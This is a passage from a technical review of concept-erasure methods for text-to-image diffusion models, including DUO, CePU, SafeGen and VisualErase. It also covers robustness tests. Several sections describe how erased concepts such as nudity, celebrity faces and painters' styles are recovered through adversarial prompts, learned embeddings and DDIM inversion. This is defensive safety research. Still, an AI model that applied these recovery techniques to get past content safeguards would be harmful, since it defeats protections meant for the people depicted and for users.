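The learned embedding recovers far less from gradient ascent and task vectors than from ESD or UCE, which is consistent with robustness coming from training on images. But the table fits at least as well with robustness coming from general damage to the model, which would make it worse at drawing churches along with everything else. STEREO gets a similar result by training against prompts, and it damages unrelated concepts about as much as gradient ascent does. Comparing the methods at edit strengths that harm unrelated concepts equally would help to separate the two explanations.

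Lu and colleagues interpret the difference as one between destroying a concept and steering the model away from it. They generated 25 images per concept from the erased name and tracked how the results changed as the erasure got stronger. Models erased with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to settle on one replacement, as if they were still guided toward the erased concept but could produce only the closest one left. ESD's replacements were more varied, though Lu and colleagues acknowledge that steering can produce consistent replacements too. Gradient ascent and task vectors also blocked most recovery from partly denoised images, but not from masked ones.

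The gradient-ascent loss contains the concept's prompt $c_f$, so like the losses of SalUn and EraseDiff, it never measures the unconditional prediction. But the version that Lu and colleagues tested has no retain set and no penalty on changing the weights, so nothing keeps the unconditional prediction from changing. The erasure can therefore more easily affect images generated from an empty prompt, as well as images of other concepts, such as barns.

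### The case for images, and for pairs

Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, make the most explicit argument for erasing with images instead of prompts. Like Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, they note that erasing one phrase leaves its synonyms, and they add that nobody can list all the synonyms in advance. They argue that prompt-based training leaves the visual concept inside the model, and they include Selective Amnesia in this criticism because it depends on prompts during training.

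A concept image doesn't specify which part of it the model should unlearn. A picture of a church on a hillside also shows grass, sky and daylight, and using plain gradient ascent to move the model away from the whole picture may damage its ability to generate those too. Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO) therefore trains on pairs of images that show nearly the same scene with and without the concept.

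A toy model with two weights, one for drawing hillsides and one for drawing churches, shows why this helps. Suppose the denoising error has the gradient (2, 1) on a picture of a church on a hill, and (2, 0) on the same hill without the church. Gradient ascent on the church picture moves the weights along (2, 1), so it changes the hillside weight twice as much as the church weight. Raising the error on the church picture while lowering it on the empty hill moves the weights along (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1), which changes only the church weight. Real networks don't assign one weight to each thing, and the cancellation holds only on average over noises and steps, but the contributions from the parts of the scene that both pictures share tend to cancel.

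This works only if the two pictures match apart from the church. If the substitute image shows a beach with a sliver of hill, its gradient might be (0.5, 0) on the same two weights. The difference is then (1.5, 1), so training removes hillsides along with churches.

Park and colleagues found that changing the words of the prompt usually changed the background and other details too, so they use SDEdit, an image-editing method, instead. Applied to churches, it would take a generated picture of a church, add noise until mostly the coarse layout is left, and denoise it with guidance away from "church" and towards something like "meadow". DUO's experiments cover nudity and violence, with 256 images per concept. For nudity, Park and colleagues ran a detector on each pair and regenerated the safe image if it found nudity there, or the unsafe image if it found none. They tried between 1 and 1,024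 pairs and saw little improvement beyond 64.

### The preference loss

DUO treats the image without the concept, $z^+$, as preferable to the concept image, $z^-$. It models the probability of that preference with a score $r$ for each image, called a reward:

$$p(z^+ \succ z^-) = \mathrm{sig}\big(r(z^+)-r(z^-)\big), \qquad \mathrm{sig}(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A generator tuned to this reward should produce high-scoring images without drifting too far from the original. The usual objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. Its exact solution is $p_\theta(z)\propto p_{\theta^*}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$, and rearranging that gives

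$$r(z) = \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(z)}{p_{\theta^*}(z)} + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for both images, so it cancels in the difference. One can therefore train the generator directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO), and researchers first used it widely on language models.

For diffusion models, denoising errors replace the likelihoods, through the same kind of bound as in Selective Amnesia. Let $\Delta$ be the change in error since training began:

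$$\Delta(z) = \|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\mathrm{sig}\big(-\beta[\Delta(z^+)-\Delta(z^-)]\big)$$

The loss falls when the error on the concept image rises relative to the error on its partner. Park and colleagues print a plus sign inside the second difference, but the loss matches their explanation only with a minus sign.

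### What beta does

Each update is scaled by $\beta\,\mathrm{sig}(-\beta g)$, where $g = \Delta(z^-)-\Delta(z^+)$ is the gap, so updates shrink as the gap grows. This is the main improvement on gradient ascent, whose updates get larger as the error rises.

Park and colleagues divide the learning rate by the same factor whenever they raise $\beta$, so training starts equally fast at every setting, but the force fades sooner when $\beta$ is higher. At a gap of 0.01, the force is 54% of its starting value with $\beta = 100$ and only 1.3% with $\beta = 500$. A high $\beta$ therefore keeps the model close to the original, whereas a low one lets it forget more. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the fading disappears and the method becomes gradient ascent on the concept images combined with ordinary training on their partners. The sample images for that extreme show lower quality and changes to unrelated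 pictures.

The fading depends only on the gap, however. Raising the error on churches by 0.05 and leaving empty hills alone gives the same gap as raising the two errors by 0.25 and 0.20, so the loss can't distinguish a precise edit from one that damages both pictures. In preliminary experiments Park and colleagues found that the preference loss alone didn't protect other images well enough. They added an output-preserving term, weighted by a constant $\lambda$:

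$$L_{\text{prior}} = \|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_T,T)-\epsilon_\theta(z_T,T)\|^2$$

This term keeps the prediction close to the original model's, but only on pure noise. At lower noise levels the latent would show some of the concept, so preserving the output there would work against the erasure. At low $\beta$, images generated from COCO captions became unrecognisable without the term but remained plausible with it.

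### Which prompt DUO trains

Park and colleagues write the losses above without a prompt and don't state which prompt the denoiser receives during training. This matters for their claim that the erasure works regardless of the prompt. If the training prompt is empty, DUO directly raises the error of the unconditional prediction on noised concept images. If it is the concept's name, DUO has the same gap as SalUn and EraseDiff.

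In either case, the erasure is likely to spread somewhat to other prompts because of which layers are trained. DUO trains low-rank adapters (small matrices added to the original weights) in every part of the denoiser except cross-attention, which Park and colleagues leave out to reduce the dependence on text. But ESD-u trains a similar set of layers, and in tests by Lu and colleagues the learned embedding still recovered 31.8% of the concepts ESD-u had erased.

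### Robustness tests

Park and colleagues measured the defence success rate, the percentage of attacks that fail. For nudity, they fed the model 95 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, which looks for prompts whose embeddings resemble the concept's, and 200 slightly altered prompts from SneakyPrompt. They also used the learned-embedding test of Pham, Marshall and colleagues. DUO's defence success rate was nearly 90% against all three. They also tested it with UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the edited model's weights to search for adversarial prompts. DUO again offered a better trade-off than ESD, UCE and SPM (a text-keyed method based on small adapters).

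They recommend $\beta = 500$ against attacks that don't use the model's weights and the more aggressive $\beta = 250$ against those that do. At $\beta = 250$, a learned embedding produced completely corrupted pictures instead of harmless ones. These count as successful defences, which is good enough for someone trying to block the content. But they are weaker evidence that the model has lost only that concept, because the learned embedding might have pushed the model into a region where it can't draw anything.

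Ordinary prompts show much less damage:

| | FID, nudity erased | CLIP score, nudity erased | FID, violence erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.52 | 30.95 | 13.52 |
| ESD | 14.07 | 30.00 | 16.87 |
| UCE | 13.95 | 30.89 | 14.04 |
| SPM | 14.05 | 30.84 | 13.53 |
| DUO, higher $\beta$ | 13.65 ($\beta = 500$) | 19.88 | 13.37 ($\beta = 1000$) |
| DUO, lower $\beta$ | 13.59 ($\beta = 250$) | 30.84 | 18.28 ($\beta = 500$) |

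The CLIP score of 19.88 is probably a misprint, since it belongs to the milder of the two settings and the stronger one scores 30.84. For violence, DUO is much more sensitive to $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ from 1,000 to 500 changes DUO's FID from the best in the column to the worst.

Violence was also harder to erase. A single adapter couldn't cover it, so Park and colleagues trained separate ones for blood, suffering, guns and horror and merged them, but defence rates were still generally lower than for nudity. The researchers suggest this is because violence is too abstract and varied. That is a particular problem for image pairs, because no single edit turns a violent scene into a peaceful one.

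DUO also worked on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, so the approach isn't tied to one architecture. The results are good evidence that DUO resists unusual wording better than the text-keyed methods it was compared with. But every attack in these experiments enters through the text encoder, so none tests whether the model can still complete a picture of the concept when the evidence for it is in the latent, the case where training on images should help most.

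### Forgetting against retention in few-step models

Many deployed generators are distilled models, which imitate a slower model's output in two to eight denoising steps instead of 50 or more. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that DUO's loss suits these models badly. In an ordinary denoiser, the error in the estimated clean latent is $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$ times the error in the predicted noise, so a loss on the noise also penalizes error in the latent. Some distilled models output a blend of that estimate and the noisy input, so the noise error no longer measures the error in the output.

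Their alternative, CePU, keeps the preference loss but replaces the noise error with a consistency error, the squared difference between the clean latents the model predicts from two nearby noise levels of the same image. A retention term also keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's on the concept-free images, under neutral prompts. Patel and colleagues describe the new error as a heuristic and give an example in which it has the opposite sign to the likelihood-based reward it stands in for, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

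They ran CePU, DUO and three other preference methods at $\beta$ values from 100 to 1,000 for erasing celebrities, and up to 2,000 for nudity. Raising $\beta$ preserved more of the original model but weakened the forgetting. CePU generally offered a better trade-off, but its curve had the same shape, so a better error measure improves the trade-off without removing it.

The celebrity results show the drawbacks of this compromise. Patel and colleagues erased Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt from a four-step model, DreamShaper-V8-LCM, using 64 pairs for each celebrity, then used a celebrity detector to check who was still recognisable. "Others" is the average for four celebrities whom the edit should not have affected.

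| | Jolie, after erasing Jolie | Others | Pitt, after erasing Pitt | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.9% | 68.0% | 57.8% | 68.0% |
| Plain preference loss | 0% | 8.6% | 0% | 25.4% |
| DUO | 0% | 26.2% | 0% | 28.1% |
| CePU | 0% | 55.1% | 0% | 58.6% |

DUO erases other famous faces here along with the target. Its pictures of anonymous people barely changed, so a general measure of damage would miss this. The pairs probably contribute. Each contrasts a celebrity with "a woman" or "a man", so the difference between the two pictures includes whatever makes a face look like a particular famous person, as well as what makes it look like Jolie. Adding pairs of matching pictures of another celebrity wouldn't help, because their difference is zero. A retain set of other celebrities would be a more direct remedy. In an older version of the same model, DUO's forgetting was also incomplete,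 with Jolie still recognisable in 28.1% of images, compared with 18.8% for CePU.

The comparison is closer for nudity. Across six sets of test prompts, DUO reduced detections in DreamShaper-V8-LCM by 90.4% and CePU by 95.8%. But CePU altered harmless pictures more, with an LPIPS of 0.083 against DUO's 0.054. LPIPS measures the perceptual difference between two images, here generated from the same prompt and noise before and after erasure, so lower is better. Because each method is ahead on one measure, results at a single $\beta$ don't show which is better. In another distilled model, SD-Turbo, CePU was ahead on both forgetting and retention.

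These experiments provide little evidence about erasure without a prompt. Both images in CePU's preference term are paired with the concept's prompt, and Patel and colleagues present this pairing as the way to make preference training target the right context. They also turn off classifier-free guidance when generating the test images, so the unconditional prediction does not affect the results.

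### Concepts with no counterpart

Pairs work best when the concept is a removable detail of a scene. An image of a church on a hillside can be paired with the same hillside without the church, but a close-up of a golf ball has no obvious counterpart. The substitute could be an orange, a tennis ball or an empty lawn, and each choice teaches the model something different about what to avoid. Patel and colleagues call the preference loss "ill-defined" for objects. *VisualErase* also relies on pairs, so it requires the same choice.

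For objects, Patel and colleagues drop the preferred image and keep only the half of the loss that pushes away from the concept:

$$L_{\text{object}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\mathrm{sig}\big(\beta\,\Delta(z^-)\big)$$

This is gradient ascent with updates that fade because of the sigmoid. It no longer has the cancellation between matching pictures, so the retention term, which now uses images of the other classes, has to protect everything else. They adapted DUO in the same way and erased each Imagenette class from DreamShaper-V8-LCM.

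| Recognised by the classifier | Original model | DUO, unpaired | CePU, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church, after erasing church | 18.4% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Tench, after erasing tench | 73.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Golf ball, after erasing golf ball | 99.4% | 55.2% | 0% |
| Average of the ten erased classes | 64.1% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Average of the classes not erased | 62.2% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

DUO removed tench almost completely, but it left golf balls in more than half the images and made churches easier to recognise than before. These runs used $\beta = 100$, the setting at which the rival preference methods forgot most, while CePU used 500. Part of the failure may come from the fading gradient, which becomes negligible once the noise error on golf balls has risen far enough, whether or not the model can still draw a golf ball. In a distilled model, that error is also a poor guide to the finished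 picture. DUO was run here without the pairs that Park and colleagues' method uses, so these results don't count against their experiments. But they show that a bounded push away from concept images can raise the denoising error as intended and still leave the concept in the pictures.

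## Erasure that also trains the model without a prompt

SalUn and EraseDiff train Stable Diffusion on noised pictures of the concept, but only with the concept's prompt. DUO may have the same limitation, since Park and colleagues don't state which prompt they use. SafeGen and VisualErase apply the forgetting loss with an empty prompt. SafeGen uses only the empty prompt and changes only the self-attention weights. VisualErase trains with and without each picture's prompt, and its experiments vary the prompt and the weights while keeping the images the same.

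### SafeGen: covering the concept with a mosaic

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) designed *SafeGen* to stop Stable Diffusion from producing explicit images whatever the prompt. Like Park and colleagues, they argue that no list of phrases can be complete, and that explicit pictures resemble one another. They therefore train on pictures alone. Each training triplet contains an explicit picture, a copy with the explicit regions automatically covered by a thick mosaic, and an ordinary photograph of people. The photograph of people comes from a separate dataset and doesn't match the other two images, so it serves as retain data, unlike the matching concept-free images in DUO. SafeGen uses only 100 triplets.

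Let $z^n$ be the latent of the explicit picture and $z^m$ the latent of its mosaic copy. SafeGen adds the same noise to both and trains the denoiser to turn the first into the second. For a single step, the loss amounts to

$$L_m = \|\epsilon_\theta(z^n_t,t,\varnothing)-(\epsilon+z^n-z^m)\|^2$$

The target is the true noise plus the difference between the two pictures, so subtracting this target should leave the mosaic. (The paper writes the noise as a sum over all steps, although the prediction is for a single step.) A second term, with nine times the weight of the first, applies the ordinary denoising loss to the photographs of people, also with an empty prompt.

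Li and colleagues change only the self-attention weights because these layers relate every position in the image to every other, which should help the model find the regions to cover. They report that editing self-attention alone works better than editing all the layers that take no text.

### Which way guidance pushes

SafeGen's loss has the opposite gap from SalUn's, because it never measures the prediction under the concept's prompt. This matters because of how guidance combines the two predictions. The formula for classifier-free guidance rearranges to

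$$\tilde\epsilon = w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-(w-1)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

At a guidance scale of 7.5, the sampler multiplies the unconditional prediction by −6.5. In the earlier example, predictions of 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 with one gave 0.95. Suppose the mosaic requires a result 0.20 higher. If only the unconditional prediction rises, to 0.40, guidance gives 0.40 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.40) = −0.35, which is 1.30 lower than before. If both predictions rise by 0.20, the result is 1.15, as intended.

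SafeGen can produce mosaics in prompted images only if its edit carries over to the prompted prediction. Li and colleagues justify their approach with sample images that no longer matched their prompts after they changed only the unconditional process. These samples show that the unconditional process strongly influences the image, but that influence could also push the image away from mosaics.

The tests suggest that the edit carries over. The table shows the percentage drop in the number of exposed body parts a detector found, compared with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

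| | SneakyPrompt, natural words | I2P, sexual prompts | Captions of explicit pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 64.9% | 47.5% | 66.4% |
| ESD | 84.2% | 63.9% | 74.4% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 81.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| SafeGen | 98.2% | 92.7% | 99.4% |

The first figure for SafeGen may be too high, because another table in the paper lists 98.2% as the score for SafeGen combined with Safe Latent Diffusion. In that table, SafeGen alone scores 92.8% on a sample of 200 SneakyPrompt prompts. Both scores are better than ESD's. On COCO captions, FID rises only from 20.05 to 20.31. The choice of training pictures matters little. Five random draws of 100 triplets left between 27 and 32 detections on the caption prompts, compared with 4,533 for the original model.

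Other groups measured smaller effects. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports that SafeGen removed 79.0% and 92.3% of detected nudity on two sets of prompts, and between 58.6% and 85.6% on four others. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) reports that SafeGen's overall rate of unsafe images was 11% across several kinds of harmful content, still the lowest among the baselines.

The mosaic has drawbacks as a substitute image. *PromptSafe* (2025) describes the results as "semantically void or vague outputs", and Li and colleagues acknowledge that SafeGen can also blur harmless pictures, such as those of nude sculptures. They report that adding such pictures to the ordinary photographs reduces the problem. The denoiser must also keep some knowledge of the concept, because it has to recognise which part of a picture to cover.

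All of these tests use a prompt. SafeGen trains the prediction that matters most when someone supplies a starting latent and no text, but Li and colleagues didn't test that case.

### VisualErase: a picture and its edited counterpart

Xiang and colleagues replace the mosaic with a realistic picture of the same scene without the concept. To erase Van Gogh's style, they took 100 images in that style and used an image editor to make ten realistic versions of each. They guided the editor with edge and depth maps to keep the layout the same. To erase Taylor Swift, they made 50 pairs by replacing her face with a synthetic one. For nudity, they made 109 pairs by adding clothes.

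In the last two cases, they copied every pixel outside the edited region from the source picture, which is stricter matching than DUO's. When they instead had a commercial image generator draw four of the celebrity scenes from written descriptions, the pictures looked good, but the poses, objects and viewpoints changed. A model trained on such pairs would learn to change those things too.

Let $z^{\text{src}}$ be the latent of the source picture and $z^{\text{ref}}$ the latent of its counterpart. Training adds noise to the source as usual, which gives $z_t^{\text{src}}$. Xiang and colleagues then ask which noise prediction would make the estimated clean latent equal the counterpart, and they train the denoiser towards the answer, $y_t$:

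$$y_t = (z_t^{\text{src}}-\alpha_t z^{\text{ref}})/\sigma_t$$

Suppose one entry of the latent is 1 in the source and 0.2 in the counterpart, with $\alpha_t = 0.8$, $\sigma_t = 0.6$ and noise of 0.5. The noised entry is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, and the target is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.2)/0.6, or about 1.57. If the denoiser predicts the true noise of 0.5, the estimated clean value is 1, the source's value. If it predicts 1.57, the estimate is (1.1 − 0.94)/0.8 = 0.2, the counterpart's value.

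The target also equals $\epsilon + (\alpha_t/\sigma_t)(z^{\text{src}}-z^{\text{ref}})$, which is SafeGen's target with the latent difference multiplied by $\alpha_t/\sigma_t$. SafeGen lacks this factor because its derivation assumes that noise is simply added to the latent, whereas Stable Diffusion also shrinks the latent. With the same numbers, SafeGen's target would be 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 and the estimated clean value would be 0.4, so the denoiser would move only part of the way to the counterpart.

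The factor makes the target depend strongly on the noise level. When $\alpha_t$ is 0.96 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.28, the latent already shows most of the picture, and the target is about 3.24. When the two values are swapped, the picture is mostly noise and the target is only 0.73. VisualErase therefore has its strongest training effect on nearly finished pictures, where SalUn's forgetting term probably has very little effect. At high noise levels, VisualErase's target stays close to the true noise. This should reduce the conflict that arises in EraseDiff without a prompt, when the denoiser has to treat two nearly identical inputs very differently.

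In regions the editor did not change, the source and counterpart match, so the target is roughly the true noise and training there amounts to ordinary denoising.

### The same target with and without the prompt

At each update, the denoiser receives the noised source twice, once with the picture's prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt. Both predictions have the same target:

$$L_{\text{redir}} = \lambda_c\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{src}},t,c)-y_t\|^2+\lambda_u\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{src}},t,\varnothing)-y_t\|^2$$

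The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_u$ are both 0.5. If both predictions reach 1.57, their difference is zero, so guidance returns 1.57 at any scale. This avoids the problem SafeGen has when only the unconditional prediction moves.

The retention loss uses the counterparts again. It keeps the edited model's predictions on noised counterparts close to those of a frozen copy of the original, with weights $\theta^*$:

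$$L_{\text{retain}} = \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{ref}},t,c_r)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t^{\text{ref}},t,c_r)\|^2$$

The prompt $c_r$ is either the source picture's prompt or an empty one, with equal probability. The counterparts are useful retain data because they show nearly the same scenes that the model is learning to change. But the two losses can conflict. If the source prompt names Van Gogh, the frozen model's prediction for a very noisy photograph will tend towards his style, and the retention loss trains the edited model to copy that prediction.

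### Changing the prompt but not the pictures

Xiang and colleagues tested each part of the loss on Van Gogh's style. They used the inversion test from their earlier paper, *TINA+* (2026). The test searches for a starting latent from which the edited model reproduces a given picture with an empty prompt. They then ran a style classifier on the result. They trained the same self-attention and cross-attention weights in every version below.

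| Training loss | Style recovered by inversion | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76% | 14.0 |
| With the picture's prompt only | 66% | 16.0 |
| With an empty prompt only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, plus retention | 0% | 14.7 |

The second row shows how well training shared weights under one prompt carries over to the empty prompt. The model could change its self-attention weights and trained on noised Van Gogh pictures with explicit targets that removed the style, but recovery fell by only ten percentage points. When the same pictures and targets were paired with an empty prompt, recovery fell by 74 points.

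General damage to the model can't explain most of the large fall, because adding retention lowers FID from 22.0 to 14.7, close to the original model's 14.0, and recovery stays at 0%. Damage was a possible explanation, as with gradient ascent, because training with an empty prompt alone raises FID to 25.3. Guidance uses the unconditional prediction for every picture, so an error in it also affects prompts unrelated to Van Gogh.

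The smaller differences mean little because the test appears to use 50 cases, so 2% is one picture. If the true recovery rate were 5%, a test of this size would still show no recoveries about 8% of the time.

The ablation also does not report how often each version draws Van Gogh's style when the prompt asks for it. That figure would be especially useful for the version trained only with an empty prompt, because guidance could push its pictures back towards the style. SafeGen's results suggest that an edit learned without a prompt often does carry over to prompted images. One possible reason for the asymmetry is that a model trained with the concept's prompt can make its new behaviour depend on those words, whereas a model trained without a prompt has to change how it responds to the picture.

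### Changing the weights but not the loss

A second experiment kept the full loss, including retention, and varied which weights could change. The prompt search is UnlearnDiffAtk, which Park and colleagues also used to test DUO.

| Weights trained | Recovered by inversion | Recovered by prompt search | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values only | 46% | 2% | 21.1 |
| All cross-attention weights | 2% | 0% | 17.4 |
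| Self-attention only | 0% | 6% | 14.2 |
| All attention weights | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |
| Everything except cross-attention | 0% | 2% | 14.5 |

Training only the keys and values leaves the style recoverable in 46% of cases, even though the loss uses concept pictures and covers the empty prompt. The structure of cross-attention may explain this. With an empty prompt, each layer has the same keys and values for every picture. Changing $W_K$ and $W_V$ changes these vectors, but not the queries used to select among them for each part of the picture. Training all the cross-attention weights also changes the queries, and recovery falls to 2%.

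The number of trainable weights may also contribute, since the keys and values have 19.2 million and cross-attention as a whole has 44.0 million. Training only the keys and values, which process the text, erases less and does more damage, so it isn't a cautious choice here.

The clearest difference in the table is between training only the weights that process text and training at least some that process the picture. Training all of cross-attention works almost as well against inversion as training self-attention alone, and self-attention alone still leaves three of 50 cases open to the prompt search. The result therefore doesn't show that Van Gogh's style resides specifically in self-attention.

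### What images contribute

These two experiments count against the hypothesis that training on concept images removes the ability to draw the concept. All the edited versions used concept images, yet recovery ranged from 0% to 66%, depending on whether the loss included an empty prompt and which weights training could change. Knowing that a method uses images is therefore little help in predicting how it will perform when someone supplies a latent instead of a word.

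Concept images could still be necessary. Every version in both experiments uses them, so the results don't establish whether a text-keyed loss would do equally well if it also trained the unconditional prediction. ESD already generates partly denoised latents from the concept's prompt, and one could apply its target to the edited model's unconditional prediction on those latents. Comparing that version with VisualErase would separate the effect of using concept images from the effect of training without a prompt.

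Images should also help because an empty prompt doesn't identify what the model should forget, so the loss needs another way to identify the concept. Noised pictures of churches do this, and matching pictures without churches show what the model should draw instead.

### Other concepts, and how far to trust the scores

VisualErase with all attention weights trained reduced recovery of Van Gogh's style to 0% in the inversion test and in six tests based on prompts or learned embeddings. Training took 14.2 minutes on one GPU, excluding the time to make the pairs.

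For Taylor Swift, inversion recovered her face in 6% of cases, compared with 100% for the original model. Three of the prompt-based tests gave rates of 4% to 8%. Xiang and colleagues show the eight pictures behind those rates and say the celebrity detector misidentified them, since none looks like Swift. They don't do the same for the inversion result.

The nudity scores depend heavily on how the images are judged. Xiang and colleagues count a recovery only if explicit anatomy is recognisable, so a blurred picture counts as successful erasure.

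| Nudity recovered by inversion | Original model | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues' combined judge | 42.4% | 0% |
| Body-part detector alone | 100% | 19.5% |

The combined judge uses a vision-language model as well as the detector. On the 83 labelled pictures used to set its thresholds, it raised no false alarms but missed four of the 19 explicit ones. The detector alone raised false alarms on covered people, armour and puppets. Both judges show a large reduction, but the exact 0% depends on the combined judge, which tends to miss explicit pictures rather than raise false alarms.

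Nudity also required a different choice of weights. Training all the attention weights left a recovery rate of 6.8%, as measured by the combined judge. Xiang and colleagues therefore adapted SalUn's mask to select 10% of the weights outside cross-attention, using gradients from their own two-part loss. Recovery fell to 0%, with an FID of 15.5. Training all the weights outside cross-attention gave 0.8% recovery, apparently a single case, and an FID of 16.7. The mask's main benefit here seems to be better images, but without a random mask for comparison, this may come from changing fewer weights rather than from which weights it selects.

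There is less evidence on objects. For tench, Xiang and colleagues show pictures without a recognisable fish but give no recovery rate, because the classifier also labels fishing scenes, blurred objects and other fish as tench. The method's hardest requirement may be the counterpart, since a close-up of a tench leaves little scene to preserve once the fish is removed.

The experiments in VisualErase, an October 2026 preprint, erase one painter's style, one celebrity and nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Xiang and colleagues also designed TINA+ and its predecessor, *TINA* (2026), so no independent group has yet confirmed the result with its own test. The forgetting loss covers only the source pictures' prompts and the empty prompt, and their inversion test uses the empty one. Inverting pictures under an unrelated prompt, such as "a photograph", would be a harder test because the loss doesn't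 cover it.

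## Tests with DDIM-inverted latents

An inversion test searches for a starting latent from which an edited model reproduces a given picture, such as a church it was edited not to generate. The test can run without text, so it bypasses the association between text and images that erasure based on prompts targets.

In the published results, the image-trained methods SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands reproduce churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench at least as often as ESD does. They should have done well on this test if training on images removed a model's ability to generate them. But inversion can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with what a model has learned, so a high recovery rate needs more scrutiny here than in a test based on prompts.

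### Running the sampler backwards

Each DDIM step computes a cleaner latent $z_{t-1}$ from a noisier one, $z_t$. Solving that step for the noisier latent gives

$$z_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}\,z_{t-1} + \Big(\sigma_t - \frac{\alpha_t\sigma_{t-1}}{\alpha_{t-1}}\Big)\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

Applying this equation repeatedly to the clean latent of a picture gives a starting latent $z_T$. However, $z_t$ appears on both sides, because the denoiser's input is the noisier latent that the equation is meant to compute. Ordinary DDIM inversion instead uses $\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t-1,c)$, the prediction at the cleaner latent, which is already known. Neighbouring latents are similar, so the error at each step is small, but the errors accumulate.

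In the earlier DDIM example, one step took an entry from 1.0 to 1.1 with a predicted noise of 0.5. Inversion reverses this step by computing 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.35 × (predicted noise). The correct prediction of 0.5 returns 1.0, but if the denoiser predicts 0.7 at the cleaner latent, inversion gives 1.07. Suppose the denoiser always predicts half the entry's value at the noisier step, which matches the original prediction of 0.5 for an entry of 1.0. Sampling from 1.07 then gives about 1.18 rather than 1.1.

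More accurate methods treat the equation as a fixed-point problem and look for a $z_t$ that makes its two sides equal. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.825 + 0.175$z_t$. Inserting 1.07 gives 1.012, inserting that gives 1.002, and the values converge to 1.0. ReNoise, the inversion method that Rusanovsky and colleagues used in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, repeatedly refines its estimates in a similar way. *TINA* uses gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the two sides.

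If inversion is exact, and generation uses the same model, prompt and guidance, the model must reproduce the picture. Inversion and generation use the same predictions in opposite directions, so any change that erasure made to those predictions cancels out. This is useful for editing photographs, but it makes it hard to test whether the model has forgotten a concept.

### Whose latent, and under which prompt

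Inversion tests differ in the prompt they use and in whether the latent is found with the edited model or another model. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of both in *M-ErasureBench*. They erased the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplanes and frogs, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ESD, UCE and Receler (a text-keyed method trained against adversarial prompts). They then inverted images generated by the original model and checked the regenerated images with an object detector.

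| Images containing the erased object | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the object | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Empty prompt, latent found on the edited model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Empty prompt, latent found on the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

The unedited model produces the object in 96.1% of images when the prompt names it, so the middle row shows nearly complete recovery. In that row the edited model both computes the latent and generates the image from it, so much of the recovery could come from the cancellation.

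A latent from the original model is a harder test because it isn't fitted to the edited weights. The edited model can reproduce the object only if its unconditional predictions still roughly follow the original's. UCE scores the same with either latent, as expected from an edit that redirects a word. ESD's lower score suggests that its edit also changed the unconditional predictions. General drift could also lower the score, though, and running the same transfer on images of unrelated objects would help distinguish these explanations.

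The empty prompt gave the highest recovery rates, possibly in part because of classifier-free guidance. With an empty prompt, the prompted and unconditional predictions are identical, so guidance changes nothing and generation can retrace the inversion. With a non-empty prompt, guidance amplifies the difference between these predictions, which the inversion may not have included. Even so, when the prompt named the erased object, latents found on the edited model recovered it more than half the time for each of the three methods.

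*TINA+* instead argues, using Van Gogh's style as an example, that an edited model resists inversion under the concept's caption because erasure counteracts the text. But Rusanovsky and colleagues also inverted pictures with their captions, and their more accurate inversion reproduced the concepts from every edited model. A caption therefore doesn't prevent recovery by itself, though it probably makes an inaccurate inversion fail sooner.

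*TINA+* also reports that ordinary inversion with an empty prompt drifts too far to restore Van Gogh's style, although Weng and colleagues recovered more than 90% of their objects this way. The scoring may explain the difference, since a detector can find a truck in a rough reconstruction, but small errors remove the fine texture that a painter's style depends on.

The benchmark contains no image-trained method, so it can't show whether training on pictures helps. The defence proposed alongside it uses cross-attention partway through generation to locate the part of the latent associated with the erased word, then replaces that part with fresh noise. This lowers recovery from latents found on the edited model to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. But the defence doesn't change the weights, so anyone who runs the model can leave it out.

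### How ordinary is the starting latent?

Rusanovsky and colleagues count an image as remembered only if the model can reconstruct it from a reasonably likely starting latent, because generation normally begins from random Gaussian noise. They tested nine erasure methods on nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench, but did not test every method on every concept. For comparison, they also inverted ordinary COCO photographs on each edited model.

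For a latent with $k$ entries, the negative log-likelihood under standard Gaussian noise is

$$\text{NLL}(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac12\|z\|^2$$

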